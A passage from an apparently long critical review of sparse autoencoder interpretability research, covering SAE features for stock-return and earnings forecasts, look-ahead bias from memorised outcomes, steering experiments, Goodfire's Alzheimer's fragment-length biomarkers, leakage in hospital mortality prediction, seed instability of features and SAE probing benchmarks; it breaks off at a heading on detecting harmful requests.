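Chen and colleagues conclude that interpretability came with better predictions, and that selecting economically relevant features contributed to the improvement. The first conclusion fits their results on returns. The reason for the improvement is less clear, because the two sets of inputs differ in more than interpretability.

The features come from layer 20, near the middle of the model, and the dense representation comes from the end. Activations have 3,584 numbers at both layers, so the full set of features gives the regression about twice as many inputs as the dense representation does. A wide non-linear expansion can help a linear probe without adding information. Running the same regression on the original layer-20 activations would separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the SAE, but the results table doesn't include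 that regression.

The choice of layer can matter a great deal. In *SAE-FiRE*, Zhang, Liu and Du (2025) used transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts, to predict whether a company's next quarterly earnings would be well above or well below analysts' forecasts. They summed each SAE feature's activity over the whole transcript, selected the most predictive features and fitted a logistic regression. On calls from the second half of 2014, 1,500 features from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B gave an AUC of 0.657. Two probes on the final layer's dense representation of the transcript's last token reached 0.628 and 0.634. The best result, 0.668, came from 4,500 features of the larger Gemma-2-9B.

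When Zhang and colleagues took the smaller model's features from a late layer instead, the AUC fell to 0.635, almost the same as the better dense probe's. An early layer gave 0.632. The SAE features therefore had an advantage at only one of the three layers, and there was no dense probe at that layer to compare them with. The inputs also covered different amounts of text. Zhang and colleagues say that summing over tokens captures patterns that the last token misses, but one could sum dense activations the same way.

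In the share-price forecast, 50 features did slightly better than 3,584 dense numbers. A larger number of inputs cannot explain this, but hindsight may explain part of it. Chen and colleagues ranked the features once, by their average weight in the regressions for all the years, so that they could use the same small set every year. The choice of features for 2019 therefore depended partly on returns up to 2023. The researchers did re-estimate the weights for each year, and the result for all 7,278 features avoids the problem because it needed no ranking.

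Chen and colleagues could test the economic labels by comparing the features they selected with an equal number picked at random from the 123,794 they set aside, or with random directions. Their table includes neither comparison, so we can't tell whether features with economic names predict returns any better than the others. The claim that selecting the economic ones improved the forecast is plausible but untested.

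Features without obvious economic meaning can be useful predictors. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025) trained a decision tree on SAE features of Gemma-2B to predict from news headlines whether a share price would rise or fall. The most important features included ones for financial terms, place names and ticker symbols, the short codes that identify companies on an exchange. Zhang and colleagues' top features included some for urban environments, American inventions and measurements in scientific texts. Both groups consider their features relevant to finance. But a feature for ticker symbols might help only because it marks a certain kind of headline, and its predictive value would then reflect a pattern in the dataset.

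### Memorised history

A language model's training text may describe the outcomes that researchers use the model to forecast. This form of leakage is called look-ahead bias. Most of the test period in the share-price study came before Google released Gemma 2 in June 2024, so the model's training text may describe what happened to the shares.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured such memories by giving Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asking whether the share price went up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". For example, Kodak announced a large government loan on 28 July 2020, and its shares rose by about 318% during the next day's trading. Without being shown any news about the loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

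Gao and colleagues then had the model classify headlines as good, bad or neutral for the company. In the years its training data covered, each step towards "good" went with a 0.21% higher next-day return. This effect was about a third stronger when the model's probability of answering "up" or "down", rather than "unknown", was one standard deviation higher. In 2024, after the training data ended, the link between recall and accuracy disappeared.

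For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small language models from scratch, each on web pages collected no later than a given year. They used each model to classify the following year's headlines, so its training data could not have included the outcomes. A portfolio based on these classifications had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20. The ratio rose to 3.65 when the 2024 model classified all the headlines, including those from years covered by its training data. Most of the forecasting success therefore did not depend on memorization, at least for models of this size. Larger models may memorize more.

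Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that contamination affects the SAE features and the dense representation alike, since both come from the same model processing the same news. They also cite evidence that small models are less likely to memorise daily returns. Their argument supports the comparison only if memorised information affects layer 20 and the final layer equally, and contamination could still distort the Sharpe ratios themselves. *SAE-FiRE* has a similar weakness because its transcripts date from 2012 to 2014. Splitting them by date kept later outcomes out of the regression, but the language model had already been trained on data from after that period.

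Some economists take the stricter view that a language model is suitable for prediction only if its training data exclude the test period, which outsiders can rarely check. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) cites this argument and describes a test, registered in advance, on news published after its models' release.

Memorization weakens even the claim that the news carries information about returns. The data processing inequality assumes that the activations depend only on the input. If training has stored the outcomes in the weights, the activations can contain information about them that the input lacks. In the Kodak case, an alert would only need to identify the event, and the model could supply the price rise from memory. A successful forecast would then show that the model had memorized the event, but not which features it computes with.

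### The regression's weights and the model's answers

Even a forecast free of all these problems would depend on weights from the researchers' regression. Gemma determined how active each feature was on each alert, and the researchers fitted each feature's weight to past returns. If Chen and colleagues had predicted trading volume instead, the weights would have changed while Gemma stayed the same.

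Four of the ten features with the largest weights were about macroeconomics, four about financial markets and two about corporate finance. Corporate finance became the largest group as more features were counted. Chen and colleagues suggest that a few broad signals apply to many companies, while corporate news matters in more varied ways. This is a reasonable hypothesis about news and share prices, and they call the analysis descriptive. They also cite the portfolios as additional evidence that Gemma can form sensible economic expectations and that the SAE doesn't impair this ability. The portfolios do show that the SAE preserves useful information, but they are weaker evidence about Gemma's expectations because the regression made the forecasts.

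In their steering experiment, by contrast, Gemma made the forecasts itself. It read each alert and answered P for a positive return or N for a negative one. A portfolio then bought the companies with positive answers and sold short those with negative ones. Without steering, Gemma answered P for 67.6% of the alerts, and the portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 4.24. Chen and colleagues then changed the layer-20 activation h at every token to

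h′ = h + αd

where d is the direction of a feature for positive sentiment and α sets the strength. At α = −100 the share of positive answers fell to 58.4%, and at α = 100 it rose to 77.4%, with gradual changes in between. Steering downwards raised the Sharpe ratio to 4.51. Asking for less optimism in the prompt was far cruder and left almost no positive answers.

Gemma's answers changed when only its activations differed, with the alerts and the model's weights held fixed. This is evidence that the feature's direction affects Gemma's answers, and it would be equally good evidence if the Sharpe ratio had fallen. The higher ratio is evidence about the market in this period, when a more cautious classifier would have earned steadier profits. The experiment doesn't settle whether Gemma relies on this feature without steering. Chen and colleagues compared steering with prompting, but not with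 adding random directions of the same length or with removing the feature.

Some of their other experiments tested whether a feature's effects match its name. Strengthening a risk-aversion feature gradually moved Gemma's choice from a stock-market fund to US Treasuries. It did not change Gemma's choice between two equally risky projects, where the higher-value one is always better. By contrast, prompts asking for more risk aversion eventually made Gemma choose the worse project. The feature's effect was fairly specific, at least on these questions.

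They also used steering to correct a mistake. On news from the 2008 financial crisis, Gemma predicted that the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills would rise, while professional forecasters expected a fall. Strengthening a feature for quantitative easing (bond purchases by a central bank) reversed the prediction. This shows that the feature can influence the forecast, but not that too little activity in it caused the mistake, since strengthening another feature linked to rate cuts might have worked as well.

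For economic forecasts like this one, Chen and colleagues also estimated how much each feature contributed to Gemma's answer. They multiplied the feature's activity by the answer's sensitivity to it:

contribution = z × ∂ℓ/∂z

Here z is the feature's activity and ℓ is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "increase" to that of "decrease". The product approximates the feature's effect on the model's answer, whereas a regression weight measures the feature's importance to the researchers' forecast. The researchers did not calculate these contributions for the share-price alerts. Doing so would show whether the features that best predict returns are also the ones that most affect Gemma's answers. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment on deceptive answers, two similar rankings overlapped only slightly.

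### Price charts and a model trained on returns

A forecast reflects the model more directly when researchers train the model itself on returns. In *When Price Charts Rhyme*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew a chart of each stock's previous 20 trading days and used DINOv2-S, an image model from Meta, to convert it into a vector of 384 numbers. To forecast a stock's return, they found the 1,000 past charts with the most similar vectors and averaged the returns that had followed them. From 2001 to 2025, a portfolio based on these forecasts had a Sharpe ratio of 2.81. They then retrained the image model on charts from 1993 to 1999 so that charts followed by similar returns would get similar vectors, and the ratio rose to 6.37.

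The same search using only prices and trading volumes, without a neural network, gave a ratio of 2.47. The data alone can therefore account for most of the original model's success. The retrained model's much higher ratio does reflect the model itself, because training on returns changed which charts it treats as similar.

To interpret the retrained model, Chen, Liu and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 features on its vectors. They ranked the features by their weights in yearly regressions on returns and inspected the charts that most strongly activated each of the top 100. Only 30 consistently responded to charts that looked alike, and the researchers grouped these into 11 patterns, such as "Sustained Uptrend". The other 70 had no consistent visual meaning even though they also ranked among the best predictors of returns, so a feature can evidently help predict returns without being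 interpretable.

The researchers then tested how much the patterns matter. When they removed the stocks that most strongly showed one pattern, the Sharpe ratio never fell below 5.90. This test changes the portfolio but not the model. In a second test, they shifted the current chart's vector away from a feature's direction and searched again for similar past charts. The largest shift along a high-volatility feature reduced the ratio to 2.32, and the average for four features was 3.45. They conclude that the features influence the forecast by changing which past charts the search finds.

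That conclusion is correct, but the search compares whole vectors, so a large shift in almost any direction would change its results. Shifts of the same size along 11 features for well-known chart patterns also reduced the average ratio, to 4.72. The difference between 3.45 and 4.72 is better evidence that the features selected for predicting returns matter more, although those four features came from the patterns whose removal had done the most damage. All these shifts change the image model's finished output, so they show which directions the search is sensitive to, but not how the model recognises a pattern in a chart.

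## Features that predict diagnoses and deaths

A feature that helps predict a disease may point to something that researchers can measure directly in patients. They can then test a claim about the disease without the model. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes such a case. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, worked with Prima Mente, which develops AI models for brain diseases, to find out how one of Prima Mente's models detects Alzheimer's disease from blood.

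### Nine features and the length of DNA fragments

Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. Some carry methyl groups, chemical marks that help control which genes are active and whose patterns differ between cell types. Prima Mente trained its model, Pleiades, on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, each representing one letter of the genetic code or a methyl group. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025) describes three sizes of the model, and Goodfire studied the largest, which has 7 billion parameters.

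Pleiades processes one fragment at a time, but a blood sample contains millions. Prima Mente therefore trained a second network to combine the activations for many fragments into one vector per region of the genome, and then combine those into one vector per person. The network predicts the diagnosis from this final vector. The data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had Alzheimer's, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex.

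Goodfire began with probes on Pleiades's last layer. The probes recovered a fragment's length and methylation accurately, and its place in the genome less well, but they could not show whether length or methylation mattered for the diagnosis. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so the researchers expected methylation to matter more.

They then trained an SAE on the same layer and applied gradient attribution, which estimates a feature's contribution from how sensitive the output is to that feature. Nine features accounted for most of the classification performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

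This is better evidence about a mechanism than the weights in a share-price regression, because the attribution traced the computation that produced the diagnosis. But much of that computation happened in the second network, which Prima Mente trained on data from 81 people. The result therefore shows what that network uses from Pleiades's last layer, not what Pleiades itself uses to predict DNA sequences.

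The name "fragment length" is also less certain than the correlation, because the nine features may instead track how the cell had packaged its DNA or how it died, both of which affect a fragment's length. Gradients describe the effect of small changes, so ablating the features would better test whether the classifier depends on them. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a page for prospective customers, lists an ablation of the main signals as one of the steps taken, but the research post discusses only the attribution.

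Goodfire also examined how Pleiades represents DNA fragments of different lengths. When reduced to three dimensions, the activations form a U-shaped curve ordered by length, with unusual curvature near 147 and 167 base pairs (the paired letters of DNA). Cells wind DNA around protein spools. Each spool holds 147 base pairs, or 167 including the stretch that links it to the next spool. Goodfire suggests that the model devotes extra capacity to these lengths. The evidence is thin, since the post describes 167 as a point of minimum curvature in one passage and as a peak in another. Fragments of about 167 base pairs are also very common in blood, so they could stand out in the activations even if the model doesn't treat them specially.

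### A classifier that does not use the model

Goodfire then calculated seven measures of fragment length for each of 354 regions of the genome, without using Pleiades. The measures included the average length and the share of very short fragments, and together they gave 2,478 candidate measurements per person. The researchers repeated their selection procedure on 100 resampled versions of the Oxford data and kept the 11 measurements selected at least 90 times. They fitted a logistic regression to those 11 and tested it on 25 people from a separate cohort, OPTIMA, which differed from the Oxford cohort in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis. For comparison, they put two kinds of measurement from earlier research through the same procedure.

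| Measurements | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated mix of cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The regression's score of 0.78 is evidence about Alzheimer's disease. A laboratory can measure fragment lengths without a neural network, and the regression would have scored the same if a person had suggested fragment length instead. The attribution is evidence about the model, and it could have been right even if the regression had failed, because the network might have relied on a length difference found only in the 81 people in Oxford.

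The regression's success makes the attribution a little more believable, because a network that detects Alzheimer's well could plausibly have found the same signal. A closer check would compare the two classifiers' predictions for each patient, especially where they are wrong. Goodfire calls the regression a distillation of Pleiades's performance, but it chose the measurements for how well they separated patients from controls, not how well they reproduced Pleiades's predictions.

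The test was very small, with only 25 people. If 12 had Alzheimer's, the AUC would be calculated from 12 × 13 = 156 patient-control pairs. Each patient would appear in 13 pairs, so a single unusual patient could move the AUC by up to 0.08. The interval for fragment length runs from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect and overlaps widely with the interval for methylation. The data favour fragment length but don't establish that it is the better signal.

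Goodfire also tried its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51 (interval 0.41 to 0.62). The company takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that had learned a quirk of how the Oxford study collected its samples would probably fail on Parkinson's data too. The success on OPTIMA is evidence against such a quirk, but limited evidence because it comes from only 25 people.

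### Confounders, commercial interest and later evidence

Goodfire acknowledges the main caveat, which is that interpretability can identify what drives a model's predictions, but not whether this reflects the disease or an artefact of data collection. Fragment length might predict Alzheimer's only because both are related to a confounder, a third factor that differs between patients and controls. For example, blood cells break down if a sample stands too long before processing, which changes the mix of fragment lengths. If one group's samples stood longer, fragment length would predict the diagnosis even if it had nothing to do with the brain.

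Goodfire and Prima Mente both gain from a positive result. Prima Mente is Goodfire's customer, and the customer page presents the work as a step towards approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced $150 million of new investment, called the biomarkers the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The research post makes a weaker claim, describing the work as an early proof of concept.

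The idea was also less novel than claimed. The review *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research* (2025) cites earlier work that found that fragmentation patterns in blood differ between people with Alzheimer's and healthy controls.

Larger studies have since supported the general hypothesis without using Pleiades. *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases* (Annapragada, Foda and colleagues, 2026) sequenced DNA from the blood of 1,576 people and found changes in fragmentation across many illnesses. A dataset description, *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, reports detecting Alzheimer's from such changes in a group of 645 people. Both mention a validation cohort of 231 people, so the studies probably share participants and may not be independent confirmations.

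The same studies show that fragmentation changes with age and with vascular and inflammatory disease, as well as with Alzheimer's. Prima Mente's patients and controls were similar in age, but they may have differed in their other illnesses, which could confound the results. In The Pathologist's *Diagnostics Explores the Fragmentome* (2026), Annapragada and co-author Victor Velculescu call their own results on neurodegenerative disease preliminary and say researchers still have much work to do to determine when a signal is specific to one disease.

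In a smaller study, *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2025), the median fragment was 167 base pairs long in 35 patients and 165 in 35 controls, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.451). This makes a large overall shift unlikely, but Goodfire measured particular regions, where lengths could differ without changing the overall median.

None of these studies tested Goodfire's 11 measurements. Goodfire said in January 2026 that validation in larger cohorts was under way. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Prima Mente is running a clinical study of Pleiades at 15 sites in the UK.

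### Predicting death from hospital records

The Alzheimer's study may be confounded. Predictions from hospital records have a more obvious problem, because the records often contain the outcome. A doctor who expects a patient to die may stop treatment and order comfort care. A model that reads the whole record can then "predict" the death from the doctor's decision.

*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) measured how much this leakage matters. It studied FlatASCEND, a small model with 14.5 million parameters that reads a patient's history as a sequence of coded events, such as a diagnosis of sepsis or a blood test in the highest fifth of results. The SAEs expanded each activation of 384 numbers into 3,072 features, of which 16 were active at a time. The researchers averaged each feature over a patient's events and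 fitted a logistic regression to predict death. They did the same with the dense representation and with counts of each event.

The study used two collections of intensive-care records, eICU and MIMIC-IV, and one of outpatient records, INSPECT. To limit leakage, it repeated the analysis using only the first 48 hours of intensive care. For outpatients, it used the first year of the record to predict death within three years.

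| Records | Part used | AUC, SAE features | AUC, dense representation | AUC, event counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | Whole stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| eICU | First 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| MIMIC-IV | Whole stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| MIMIC-IV | First 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| INSPECT | Whole record | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |
| INSPECT | First year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

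The SAE features did best every time with whole records, but never with the shorter windows. On eICU the remaining gap is too small to matter. On MIMIC-IV and INSPECT the features did worse than counting events, though the INSPECT test included only 41 deaths. The dense representation beat the counts in all three collections, so FlatASCEND had made some of the information easier to extract, but the SAE lost that advantage on MIMIC-IV and INSPECT.

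Leakage might favour SAE features in particular, because a sparse feature is well suited to detecting a single event that reveals the outcome. Suppose a stay contains 100 events and one feature is active only on a comfort-care order, with a value of 5. Its average over the stay is 0.05 for patients with the order and exactly 0 for everyone else, which separates the two groups perfectly. A number in the dense representation might also rise by 5 on that event, but it varies at every other event too. If that variation has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent between events, the average has a standard deviation of 0.1. The rise of 0.05 is then half a standard deviation and gives an AUC of only about 0.64. The real gap would be smaller, because a probe can combine all 384 numbers.

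The leakage may have been even more direct. Sainsbury and colleagues say they left an explicit death token out of the event counts, but they don't mention removing it from the sequences they gave the model. If it remained, a feature could have detected it. This would help explain why, on eICU, using the whole stay instead of 48 hours raised the score for event counts only from 0.827 to 0.855, while the score for SAE features rose to 0.998. The order of events, which counts ignore, could also explain some of the difference.

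A 48-hour window does not remove every leak either. A patient who dies on the second day may have a comfort-care order on the first, and the study does not describe excluding such patients. The 48-hour scores are more trustworthy than the others, but they may still be somewhat too high.

On whole records, SAE features predicted death better than the dense representation did, but predicted length of stay worse. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that SAEs preserve discrete events and discard the small activations that encode quantities. When they allowed 128 active features instead of 16 on INSPECT, the AUC for death rose from 0.929 to 0.960, while predictions of length of stay became worse than guessing the average. They argue that if SAEs simply lost information, allowing more features would have shrunk the gaps on both tasks. But this experiment also used whole records, so its results may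 partly reflect how well SAEs isolate events that leak the outcome.

The researchers also tested whether FlatASCEND uses some of its features. Warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, raises a blood measure called INR, and the model reproduces this link when it generates future events for a patient. The researchers removed features associated with high INR and checked whether the link weakened. In three of four versions of the experiment, this changed the link more than removing the same number of random features did on average. But in all four, the change was within the range produced by removing random features, so the experiment did not establish that the model relies on the features associated with high INR. The experiment also tested only a drug's effect, so it provides little evidence about the features that predicted death.

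### Ten features for a medical image

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from two image models, using 909,873 slices from CT and MRI scans. With BiomedParse, a model for medical images, just 10 features recovered 87.8% of the dense representation's AUC of 0.907. With DINOv3, a general-purpose model, 10 features recovered 82.4% of the dense representation's AUC of 0.912.

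These percentages sound higher than they are, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. For BiomedParse, 87.8% of 0.907 is about 0.80. Guessing would "recover" 55% of the dense score, and the 10 features recover about 73% of the dense representation's advantage over guessing:

(0.80 − 0.50) / (0.907 − 0.50) ≈ 0.73

That is still a lot for 10 features. An SAE trained on a version of BiomedParse with random weights reached only 0.61 to 0.65, even with all its features, so the result depends on what the model learned. The task was to recognise anatomy, such as which organs appear in a slice, and the scans included no cases of disease. The result shows that a few features can summarise what an image contains, but not whether they could support a diagnosis.

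In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) came closer to diagnosis with chest X-rays. They asked an AI model to describe each feature from the images that activated it most, then to use the description to pick out other images that activated the feature. The AI model was right more than 70% of the time for 21 distinct SAE descriptions, including "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" (fluid in the lungs with an enlarged heart). Only two of the 512 numbers in the original model's vector scored above 70%, but the SAE had 8,192 features and so 16 times as many chances. The distribution of scores, which doesn't depend on that difference, also favoured the SAE, but less strongly. Neither comparison tested whether the X-ray model uses these features.

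### Features that change with the random seed

An SAE starts training from random values set by a number called the seed. Sainsbury and colleagues trained their SAE three times on the same layer with different seeds. They paired features from different runs and counted a pair as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees or less). Only 21% of the features met this threshold in every comparison. The main results on predicting death appeared stable in the runs they examined, but the features responsible for the predictions changed.

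FlatASCEND was the same in every run. If a feature is one of the model's own variables, changing the seed of a separate network cannot remove it. In MIMIC-IV, the feature that best predicted death on its own responded to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, together with a raised white blood cell count. Another run could instead have one feature for troponin alone and another for raised white cells in patients on antibiotics. Both sets of features could predict death equally well, even if FlatASCEND used only one of them, or neither.

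SAEs trained on language models show the same instability. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, a much larger one. Both Pythia SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

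Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that their figure was lower because FlatASCEND is small, but Paulo and Belrose generally found more agreement in smaller models. A more likely reason is that Sainsbury's test was stricter, requiring agreement across all three runs. Short training may be another, since Paulo and Belrose found that agreement grows as SAEs train for longer. They also found that the older ReLU design was more stable than the TopK design that both studies used.

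Features that appear in only one run could still be real, because a model might have far more variables than any one SAE can capture, and each run could find a different selection of them. Many unshared features were easy to interpret, which fits this explanation. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest partner in the other run responded to fragments of longer words. However, if every run were finding features from the same fixed set, enough runs should cover it. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. That share was falling slowly as SAEs were added, and the curve that best fitted the data levelled off above zero.

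Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the most detailed account of what changes between runs. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, under a looser matching rule than Paulo and Belrose's. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as strings of letters.

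Removing the stable features also worsened the SAE's reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features did. So a feature that recurs in many runs is a better candidate for something the model uses. Recurrence doesn't prove that the model uses the feature, because a strong pattern in the data could produce the same feature in every run even if the model doesn't use it.

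Together, the unstable features occupied similar subspaces of the activations in different runs, even though their individual directions changed, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data whose true features they had chosen. The SAEs found the right subspace but not the right features within it. Predictions can survive a change of seed because the information lies in the subspace. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

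Instability is less of a threat to Goodfire's conclusion about Alzheimer's because that conclusion concerns fragment length, a property all nine features share. Another seed might well replace those features, but the conclusion would still hold if researchers trained SAEs from several seeds and traced the diagnosis to fragment length each time. Goodfire's post doesn't report such a test.

### Models as sources of hypotheses

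Goodfire presents interpretability as a way to choose which hypotheses to test. A model trained on far more data than a person could read may have learned a signal that nobody has considered, and researchers with a limited laboratory budget need to know what to test first. Hu and colleagues similarly treat a model's mechanism as a hypothesis about the world.

A hint can be useful without being certain. Suppose that 5% of the candidate signals in a field are real, and that a study detects a real signal 80% of the time and wrongly confirms a false one 5% of the time. After one positive study, the probability that the signal is real is

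(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 46%

If a model's hints raised the share of real signals among the candidates from 5% to 20%, a candidate with the same positive study would have an 80% chance of being real. Laboratories would waste less work, even though most of the model's hints would still be wrong.

One success cannot show whether interpretability raises the share of hypotheses that prove correct. Researchers would have to track many hypotheses drawn from models and compare their success rate with that of hypotheses chosen in other ways at similar cost. The comparison matters because other methods can lead to similar hypotheses. For example, Goodfire's choice of measurements also drew on cancer research that had linked short DNA fragments to disease, and other scientists found changes in fragmentation in Alzheimer's without interpreting a model.

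Researchers don't strictly need a faithful decomposition to find real signs of disease. An SAE could misdescribe Pleiades and still lead them to a real sign of Alzheimer's, and a faithful decomposition could reveal that a model relies on a worthless artefact. Faithfulness would make the search more efficient if the model's own variables tend to match real causes or signs of disease. It would also help researchers recognise an artefact, because they would know what to look for in how the data were collected.

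The hypothesis has to be tested on independent data, which a larger sample doesn't always provide. If the patients' blood comes from memory clinics and the controls' blood from a volunteer centre, thousands more samples collected the same way would reproduce any difference in handling and make that difference look more certain. A better study would collect and process every sample identically, include people with other illnesses that alter DNA fragments, and fix the measurements and thresholds before anyone sees the diagnoses.

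## Benchmarks that score features on labelled data

When features fail to predict share prices or diagnoses, the features may be poor, or the outcome may be partly random. Texts with human labels avoid much of this uncertainty, because a reader can usually tell what language a document is in or whether a review is positive. Researchers have therefore used such texts to build benchmarks, or standard collections of test tasks, for comparing SAEs with one another and with ordinary probes.

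### Usefulness as a substitute for a list of true concepts

Researchers have no list of the concepts a language model uses to check an SAE's features against, so most early studies judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few active features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of why this is not enough. An infinitely wide SAE with only one feature active at a time could rebuild every activation perfectly by having a separate feature for each, but it would explain nothing about the model.

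In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) proposed judging SAEs by their usefulness, reasoning that if SAEs help people understand models, they should improve results on a practical task where success is hard to fake. They chose probing because they had reason to expect an improvement there. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B has to learn 3,584 weights, so it can easily fit chance patterns when examples are few or unreliable. If an SAE has already isolated the relevant concept in a few features, a probe on those features has far fewer weights to learn.

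### How closely one feature matches a concept

*SAEBench* scores SAEs on eight measures, including sparse probing. The sparse probing measure uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as recognising a person's profession from a biography or the programming language of some code. For each task, Karvonen and colleagues averaged each feature's activation over the text, picked the k features whose averages differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a logistic regression on them. They focused on k = 1, which measures how closely a single feature matches the concept.

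A probe on equally few entries of the original activation vector had an accuracy of 0.65, and all the SAEs did significantly better. This supports the idea that SAE features are easier to read than the entries. However, the comparison favoured the SAEs. The largest had about 65,000 features to choose from, compared with about 2,300 entries, and superposition gives little reason to expect a concept to match a single entry.

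Different SAEs scored within a narrow range, so the scores were of limited use for choosing between designs. The scores also didn't track reconstruction quality. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific features together in nested groups, were somewhat worse at reconstructing activations but among the best at sparse probing.

Two other measures in *SAEBench* remove features and record the effect on classifiers that the researchers trained, not on the language model's output. These measures can show how well an SAE separates two concepts, such as gender and profession, but not whether the model uses the features for either concept.

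### Testing SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether SAE features help someone who already has good probes. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, with tasks ranging from simple ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. In most experiments, they used the activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B on the last token of each text.

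To choose features for a task, they calculated the mean difference for each feature i:

Δᵢ = |average of fᵢ on positive examples − average of fᵢ on negative examples|

They kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on the weights' absolute values.

This selection rule is quick, but it can miss the best feature. Suppose feature A has a value of 10 on 30% of the positive examples and 0 on everything else, while feature B has a value of 2 on every positive example and 0 on every negative one. The mean differences are 3 for A and 2 for B, so a probe allowed only one feature would use A, with an AUC of 0.65, although B separates the examples perfectly. A probe with 16 or 128 features would probably include both.

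The competitors were five methods applied to the dense representation:

- logistic regression;
- logistic regression on the activations' main directions of variation;
- nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the most similar training examples;
- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees;
- a small neural network.

Each method had ten settings to choose from, and the researchers used validation examples (set aside from the training data) to pick the best.

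They then applied a test they call the "quiver of arrows". Each probing method is an arrow, and a practitioner uses whichever does best on the validation examples. The benefit of adding SAE probes is

gain = test AUC of the method chosen with SAE probes available − test AUC of the method chosen without them

Adding SAE probes to the available methods can lower test performance. If the best baseline scores 0.92 in validation and 0.91 on the test, and an SAE probe scores 0.93 and 0.90, a practitioner who goes by validation scores will choose the SAE probe and lose 0.01 on the test. The evaluation therefore reflects real use, because the method is chosen before anyone sees the test results.

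| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks; average performance fell slightly |
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Class imbalance | From 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | Worse on average than logistic regression |
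| Shifted inputs | Eight tasks with changes such as translation or altered names | Often worse than logistic regression |

When labels were noisy or inputs were shifted, the validation examples no longer resembled the test examples, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. They found no average improvement on Llama-3.1-8B either, though they did not test shifted inputs on that model.

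SAE probes did perform better on some individual datasets. A researcher who tested only one of those datasets would have reported a success, so better performance on a single forecasting task, such as predicting earnings surprises, is weak evidence that SAE features are better predictors in general.

The results also depend on the baseline. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets against probes on the last token's dense activation, up from 2.2% when both used only the last token. They then added a dense probe that learned which tokens to attend to, and the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%, so much of the apparent benefit had come from using more of the text. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work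 on SAE Probing*, they write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

One failure shows why features can do badly on shifted inputs. A feature described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments" detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but 0.64 in French translations. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The English test could not have revealed that the feature, despite its description, depended heavily on the English words.

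### Detecting harmful requests

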